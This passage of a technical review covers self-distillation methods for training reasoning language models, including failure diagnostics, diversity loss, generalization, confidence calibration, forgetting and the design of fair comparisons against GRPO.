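| Truncation grows under an exact loss | The teacher gives high scores to overlong text | Rank saved rollouts by teacher score | Mask truncated responses or add a reference penalty |
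| Marker rate rises, fewer responses reach an answer | Endless self-correction | Find where the correct answer first appears | Try a reference penalty or frozen rollouts |
| Entropy keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls | A moving teacher is absorbing the student's drift | Continue from a checkpoint with the teacher frozen | Keep the teacher frozen |

The length-tail ratio and the jumps in KL after a refresh, both discussed earlier, can help us choose when to run the checks, but neither identifies a cause.

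### An invented log

The following invented log describes a reasoning model whose self-teacher sees full solutions and whose loss has no cap. The developer copies the student into the teacher right after the probe at step 100. The probe has 200 problems, four responses to each and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Training reward comes from the training problems, and everything else comes from the probe.

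| Step | Training reward | Accuracy | Mean length | Truncated | Markers per response | Per 1,000 tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 50% | 8,000 | 4% | 96 | 12 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 51% | 7,000 | 3% | 84 | 12 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 51% | 6,000 | 2% | 66 | 11 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.63 | 47% | 5,000 | 2% | 35 | 7 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 44% | 4,500 | 2% | 27 | 6 | 0.28 |
| 125 | 0.60 | 41% | 6,000 | 12% | 72 | 12 | 0.29 |
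| 150 | 0.41 | 25% | 11,000 | 48% | 220 | 20 | 0.15 |

Step 0 is the baseline. The developer has run this probe twice and knows roughly how much each number varies.

At step 25, responses are an eighth shorter and contain an eighth fewer uncertainty markers, so the markers are as frequent as before relative to length. Accuracy hasn't changed either, so the run can continue.

The rate has fallen to 11 at step 50, which could be chance. The step 50 checkpoint is still the last one without a clear problem, so it is worth keeping.

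The developer should pause the run at step 75. The four-point drop in accuracy is not conclusive on its own, because the standard error of a change between two probes can be as large as 2.5 points. But the marker rate has also fallen by more than a third since the previous probe, and the training reward is still rising while held-out accuracy is not. During the pause, the developer should draw more responses to the probe problems and score the saved rollouts with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt.

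By step 100, accuracy is seven points lower than at step 50, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. The higher training reward would make refreshing the teacher look justified, but doing so now is a mistake because the next targets would come from a student that expresses much less uncertainty than it used to.

The probe at step 125 is the easiest to misread as the student checking its work again, because mean length has recovered and the marker rate is back to exactly 12 per 1,000 tokens. The truncation figure suggests that these averages combine two failures, with most responses still short and confident and a minority repeating themselves. The 12% of responses that hit the limit account for 1,920 of the 6,000 tokens in the mean, so the rest still average only about 4,600. If those shorter responses still have 6 markers per 1,000 tokens, the truncated ones must have about 25.

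At step 150, nearly half the responses never finish. Entropy has halved since step 125, probably because repeated text is easy to predict. The developer should stop the run, restore the student from step 50 and the original teacher, and change what the teacher sees before trying again. Masking the truncated responses at this point would address the looping but would not restore the expressions of doubt that the student lost earlier.

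## Testing the finished model

A self-distilled student can have higher average accuracy on familiar problems and still be worse to use. Evaluators need separate tests for whether it solves fewer problems even with many attempts at each, fails on problems it hasn't trained on, states the same high confidence for right and wrong answers, or has lost skills it had before.

### Average accuracy and coverage

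If a model answers each test problem k times, mean@k is the share of all answers that are correct, and pass@k is the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Suppose a test has ten problems. A "coin-flip" model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while a "six-problem" model always solves the same six and never the other four.

| Model | mean@16 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
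|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99998 |
| Six-problem | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The six-problem model is better for a user who reads only one answer. If a program can check the answers, as unit tests do for code, the coin-flip model is better because it solves almost every problem within a few tries. It is also a better starting point for GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct or all incorrect.

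A tester can estimate pass@k for several values of k from one set of samples. If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the chance that k of them chosen at random include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 for that problem is 0.73. The slope of the curve from pass@1 to pass@16 then shows how much extra attempts help.

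### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

SDPO often shows its teacher a correct rollout sampled from the student. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) argues that this favors whichever correct solution the student already writes most often. That solution is most likely to become the demonstration, and the teacher scores rollouts higher when they resemble its demonstration.

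They compare the best possible outcomes of two kinds of training, each with a KL penalty that keeps the student near its initial version. With a reward, the best student multiplies the initial probability of every correct response by the same factor. If one correct method was three times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. With self-distillation, the best student is

new(y) ∝ old(y) · exp( average of log( old(y | demonstration) / old(y) ) / (1 + β) )

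where y is a whole response, β is the strength of the penalty and the average is over demonstrations. The expression inside the average is the mutual information described earlier, for whole responses instead of tokens. Two correct responses keep their ratio only if the demonstrations support both equally.

In an invented example, method A starts out three times as likely as method B, so three quarters of the demonstrations use A. Seeing a demonstration of either method multiplies the teacher's odds of using it by four, so the teacher's ratio of A to B is 12 to 1 after a demonstration of A and 3 to 4 after one of B. The formula averages these ratios on a log scale, weighted by how often each demonstration occurs. The student ends at 6 to 1 without a penalty and at about 4.2 to 1 with β = 1. If the unpenalized student then becomes the teacher and also generates the next demonstrations, the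 ratio grows to about 16 to 1, and after another round to about 55 to 1.

The derivation assumes a teacher frozen at the initial weights, but SDPO's teacher usually changes during training. The derivation also idealizes the reward-trained student. Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that real GRPO runs narrow a model's responses too, as a side effect of optimization.

### Finding more than one route

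One task built to measure variety directly requires a model to find a path through a graph. Four chains of nodes lead out from a central start, and the node names in each chain share a theme, such as birds or fruits. Two chains end at the target shape and two at distractors. In the training graphs, some routes to a target have 11 nodes and others have 15, so a model can do well by learning to find only the short ones.

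They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 graphs for 1,000 steps, using GRPO, GRPO with a bonus for exploring different themes, or self-distillation. They tested the models on new graphs of the same kind and on two harder sets:

- In the "larger" graphs, every route has 20 nodes. Self-distillation had the best pass@1 here, but its accuracy rose very little with extra attempts.
- In the "harder" graphs, every route has 11 nodes, but a missing edge blocks the way to one of the targets. Self-distillation solved essentially none of these.

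The self-distilled models also visited the fewest themes across 64 attempts at each graph. Ordinary GRPO visited fairly few as well, and adding the bonus raised its number substantially.

The students still explored few themes when the teacher was given demonstrations from other models, however varied those demonstrations were. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, because in the example above an equal mix of demonstrations would leave the ratio at 3 to 1. The teacher's own preferences or the optimization itself must also reduce variety.

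### Sixteen attempts at a multiple-choice question

Nicolicioiu and colleagues then trained two larger models on the science questions used to evaluate SDPO. The table gives each method's percent accuracy at its best checkpoint, averaged over four subjects and three seeds.

| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 |
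| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7 | 75.3 |

The Qwen figures compare two separately trained models. The GRPO model scored 71.9 on pass@1 and 83.6 on pass@16, while the self-distilled model scored 73.4 and 78.5. Robert and Qader describe these differences as a rise and a fall, but the table has no row for the untrained models, so it can't show whether self-distillation reduced their coverage or GRPO merely increased it more. Chance could explain the 1.5-point difference in pass@1, since the standard deviation across GRPO's seeds was 2.0. The 5.1-point difference in pass@16 is much larger than the standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.6.

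Which method scores higher with 16 attempts varies by subject. For Olmo on biology, GRPO's score rose from 50.2% with one attempt (pass@1) to 80.9% with 16 (pass@16), while self-distillation with one demonstration rose only from 53.4% to 56.4%. On materials science, self-distillation scored higher on both measures.

The multiple-choice format makes these results hard to interpret. A model that picked one of four options at random would have a pass@16 of 99%, so a high score can come from guessing or from a variety of useful approaches. Taking a majority vote over the 16 answers, or removing the options and asking for a written answer, would help distinguish the two. The path-finding results are stronger evidence of lost variety because a model is unlikely to guess a valid route of 11 to 20 nodes.

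Shenfeld and colleagues trained with expert demonstrations and found that self-distillation improved pass@k at every k up to 128. They compared it with the untrained model and supervised fine-tuning but not with GRPO, so its coverage could still be lower than GRPO's.

### New problems, not just new tests

SDPO's best-known coding result was measured on its own training problems, with only half of the tests held back. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment after splitting the problems into two halves. They trained on one half for 200 steps, using four seeds, and tested on both. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the held-out problems.

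| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO's gains on the training problems were large and mostly carried over to held-back tests. Qwen3-8B gained 23.1 points on the tests used in training and 18.4 on the held-back ones. Held-back tests therefore detect a program that fits only the tests used in training, but not a model that has learned the solutions to particular problems. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs per training problem than GRPO, counting programs with the same syntactic structure as one.

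Half of the benchmark is about 65 problems, so 2.5 points is less than two problems. Qwen3-8B's small drop could be chance, but GRPO scores higher than SDPO on all three models. The training half is just as small, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that SDPO generalizes worse from small training sets.

The length of the run also affected the ranking. At 80 steps, where Hübotter and colleagues compared the methods, SDPO led on the training problems. GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps, but SDPO kept its lead on Olmo.

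Adhinarta and colleagues also checked whether each method's first update pointed in a direction that would raise the reward on the unseen problems. For Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity with that direction was +0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO, which fits the final results. For Olmo with SDPO it was +0.06, yet that model lost 9.9 points, so measuring the gradient at the start of training can't replace testing the finished model.

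### Doubt in the reasoning and confidence in the answer

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Losing words such as "wait" and "maybe" doesn't necessarily make a model less calibrated. It can reason without them and still be right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence. A model that hesitates throughout its reasoning can also be poorly calibrated, for example if it reports 99% confidence in answers that are wrong half the time.

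Few studies have measured calibration after self-distillation. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, provide the main comparison. They asked models to end each response with a confidence between 0 and 1 and computed several measures:

- The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy.
- Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by their size. If 80 answers at 0.9 are right 75% of the time and 20 answers at 0.5 are right half the time, the ECE is 0.12.
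- Strict pairwise ranking is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as failures.

The ranking measure is needed because ECE can be zero even when a model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero.

The next table gives mean confidence, followed by the overconfidence gap in percentage points. SDFT is Shenfeld and colleagues' method.

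| Model and task | Untrained | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.90 (58.7) | 0.97 (48.1) | 0.94 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.97 (32.4) | 1.00 (32.0) | 0.97 (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 0.83 (49.3) | 0.88 (43.0) | 0.95 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tool use | 0.91 (36.7) | 0.98 (30.5) | 0.99 (30.5) |

Mean confidence rose in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two shrank each time. These figures support a milder claim than their conclusion that self-distillation makes overconfidence worse. SDPO also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than GRPO in three of the four settings, so the results don't show that a better-informed teacher harms calibration more than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

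The damage is clearer on tool use, where SDFT lowered Qwen3-8B's strict pairwise ranking from 0.396 to 0.085. The model gave nearly every answer the same score, with a mean confidence of 0.996. The ranking also fell for Olmo on science but rose in the other two settings.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high confidence to the teacher, which has a solution in its prompt and so rates the answer as likely to be correct. They also mention that the confidence score in the teacher's context was originally near 1. The student may therefore have learned part of its confidence from a teacher that was copying this score.

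Their remedy trains the confidence separately:

1. The student answers the question several times, and a checker works out the success rate.
2. The code writes this rate over the confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's context.
3. Training continues with the usual loss.

If three of eight attempts succeed, the student learns to report a confidence of about 0.38. On tool use, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of SDPO-trained Qwen3-8B from 0.298 to 0.133, while accuracy rose from 66.2% to 70.9%. Eight attempts were enough, and SDPO already generates that many.

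Rewarding calibration directly has had mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, RLCR, one such method, lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on science to 0.143, but the model's accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 80.6% under SDPO. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar attempt on Qwen3-14B. Stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 steps, while accuracy in the main stretches of the run varied from 69% to 81%. Those runs were only lightly tuned. From the same starting checkpoint, the paper's self-distillation method reached an ECE of 0.031 on questions like those in training.

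None of these measurements shows whether the students that lost the most uncertainty markers also became the worst calibrated. A developer could test this by prompting the students in Kim and colleagues' experiments for a confidence estimate after each answer.

### The dispute over forgetting

Forgetting is a loss of skills the model had before training. Shenfeld and colleagues report that self-distillation largely avoids it, as do Hübotter and colleagues. But Adhinarta and colleagues report serious losses, and so do Wang and colleagues, whose models sometimes collapsed in sequential training. These experiments differ in almost every respect.

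| Study | Training | Compared with | Tested on | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Three skills in sequence | Supervised fine-tuning | The three skills and six general benchmarks | Earlier skills survive |
| Hübotter and colleagues | One coding task | GRPO and supervised fine-tuning | Three general benchmarks | Slightly less forgetting than GRPO |
| Wang and colleagues | Four tasks in sequence | GRPO | Ten benchmarks | More forgetting than GRPO |
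| Adhinarta and colleagues | One of five tasks | GRPO | The other four tasks | Large losses after science training |

Part of the conflict disappears when comparisons with supervised fine-tuning are separated from comparisons with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on other people's text can change a model a lot, so self-distillation can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning but more than GRPO. Robert and Qader suggest this ordering. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why self-distillation causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In its theoretical model, supervised fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct paths that conflict with the new task towards zero, while self-distillation preserves the ability to produce correct answers to earlier tasks. The theory doesn't compare self-distillation with GRPO.

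Hübotter and colleagues' result contradicts the second half of the ordering by a small margin. The untrained model averaged 43.5 on the general benchmarks, SDPO's final checkpoint 42.4 and GRPO's 41.8. The 0.6-point gap between SDPO and GRPO has no error bars. Both trained models lost some ability to follow open-ended instructions.

The losses in the other direction are much larger. Adhinarta and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on each of five tasks for 200 steps. The table gives final accuracy on the trained task and the average change on the other four, in points.

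| Training task | SDPO, same task | SDPO, others | GRPO, same task | GRPO, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5 | −12.8 | 51.0 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7 | −16.6 | 68.9 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5 | −7.1 | 76.2 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1 | −12.5 | 72.4 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5 | +0.9 | 66.3 | −2.1 |

Greater learning can't explain all of the forgetting. On materials science, SDPO learned slightly less than GRPO and still lost 7.1 points elsewhere.

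Two differences could explain why Hübotter and colleagues found smaller losses. Their coding runs lasted about 80 steps, and in the longer runs SDPO's accuracy on several untrained tasks peaked early and then declined. The choice of test probably matters too. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics using SDPO with a frozen teacher, its score fell only 0.6 points on a general-knowledge test but 4.2 on GPQA and 7.1 on logic puzzles. They also measured how similar each test was to the training data. Losses were largest on moderately similar tests, while scores on very similar and very different tests mostly improved. A general benchmark can therefore miss damage to skills close to the new one.

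A model can score lower on a test without having lost the skill. A model trained on multiple-choice science might answer a tool request in the wrong format. The tester can count how many outputs are valid tool calls, then repeat the test with one worked example in the prompt. If the example restores accuracy, the model still has the skill but no longer uses the right format without an example.

Some forgetting can be reversed without more training. Mathematics training lowered a model's GPQA score from 62.9% to 58.7%, and Wang and colleagues raised it to 62.3% by averaging the weights from before and after that training. A variant that kept only the largest directions of change restored more of the logic score, but accuracy on AIME fell from 56.4% to 50.2%.

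### Designing a fair comparison

Many published gains are small enough to depend on how the researchers tested the model. One problem on a 30-question AIME paper is worth 3.3 points. Robert and Qader cite a difference of up to 15 points when the same model generates answers with two different random seeds. Sampling 16 answers per problem reduces that noise, but not the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems.

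Results can vary between training seeds, and sampling repeatedly from one trained model doesn't measure that variation. In Adhinarta and colleagues' experiment, the four models trained on physics with SDPO averaged 12.5% on tool use, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. A study with only one run could have reported either a near-total loss of tool-use ability or a much milder one.

Picking the best checkpoint inflates scores further. OPSD's 43.9% on AIME 2025 with the smallest model was the best result of a run that ended at 41.1%. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Developers should therefore choose the best checkpoint on one set of problems and report its accuracy on another. They should also report the final checkpoint's score, to show whether accuracy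 had fallen by the end of training. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared ten self-distillation methods with GRPO on four agent benchmarks and found that no method was best on all of them, and that training had been unstable in some runs with strong final results.

A fair compute budget covers generation, teacher passes and updates, and its size can determine which method performs better. GRPO overtakes SDPO late in training, so a comparison that stopped at 80 steps would miss it. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that their method takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, so comparing the two at equal numbers of steps would also be misleading. Plotting accuracy against total GPU time for each method is better.

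The test should cover every mode in which people will use the model. With thinking off, Adhinarta and colleagues' best OPSD checkpoints of Qwen3-8B averaged 33.1% on three mathematics competitions, up from 19.3%. But across the Qwen3 models, students of thinking teachers wrote responses 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, up to 70% of which closed a thinking block that was already closed. The students had largely learned to think in a mode meant for direct answers. Showing the teacher the solution wasn't necessary for this, since Qwen3-8B averaged even higher, 44.6%, with a thinking teacher that hadn't seen it.

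A sound test of a reasoning model could then run as follows.

1. **Fix the comparison before training.** Include the untrained model, GRPO and the self-distilled student, with three training seeds for each method and equal GPU time. Add a student whose teacher saw mismatched solutions if the claim is that the right solution helped.
2. **Repeat it outside the Qwen family.** Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, and Olmo has already given different results in several of these experiments.
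3. **Use at least 200 new problems.** Some should come from types absent from training, and some should postdate the model's training data. Robert and Qader cite evidence that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory.
4. **Collect 16 answers per problem at the full token limit.** Report mean@16, a majority vote and the pass@k curve, and ask for a confidence in a separate set of runs so that the request doesn't change the main scores.
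5. **Retest earlier skills.** Choose tasks close to the new one as well as general benchmarks, and grade format separately from content.
6. **Compare the models problem by problem.** Differences on the same problems are less noisy than separate averages. Resampling whole problems, not individual answers, gives an interval that reflects how few problems there are.

With two model families, 14 models must each produce 3,200 answers, for a total of 44,800 before the confidence and skill tests. That is more text than some of the training runs generate. A developer can start with one seed of each method and stop if the student has plainly lost a skill, but confirming a small gain requires the full set of models.
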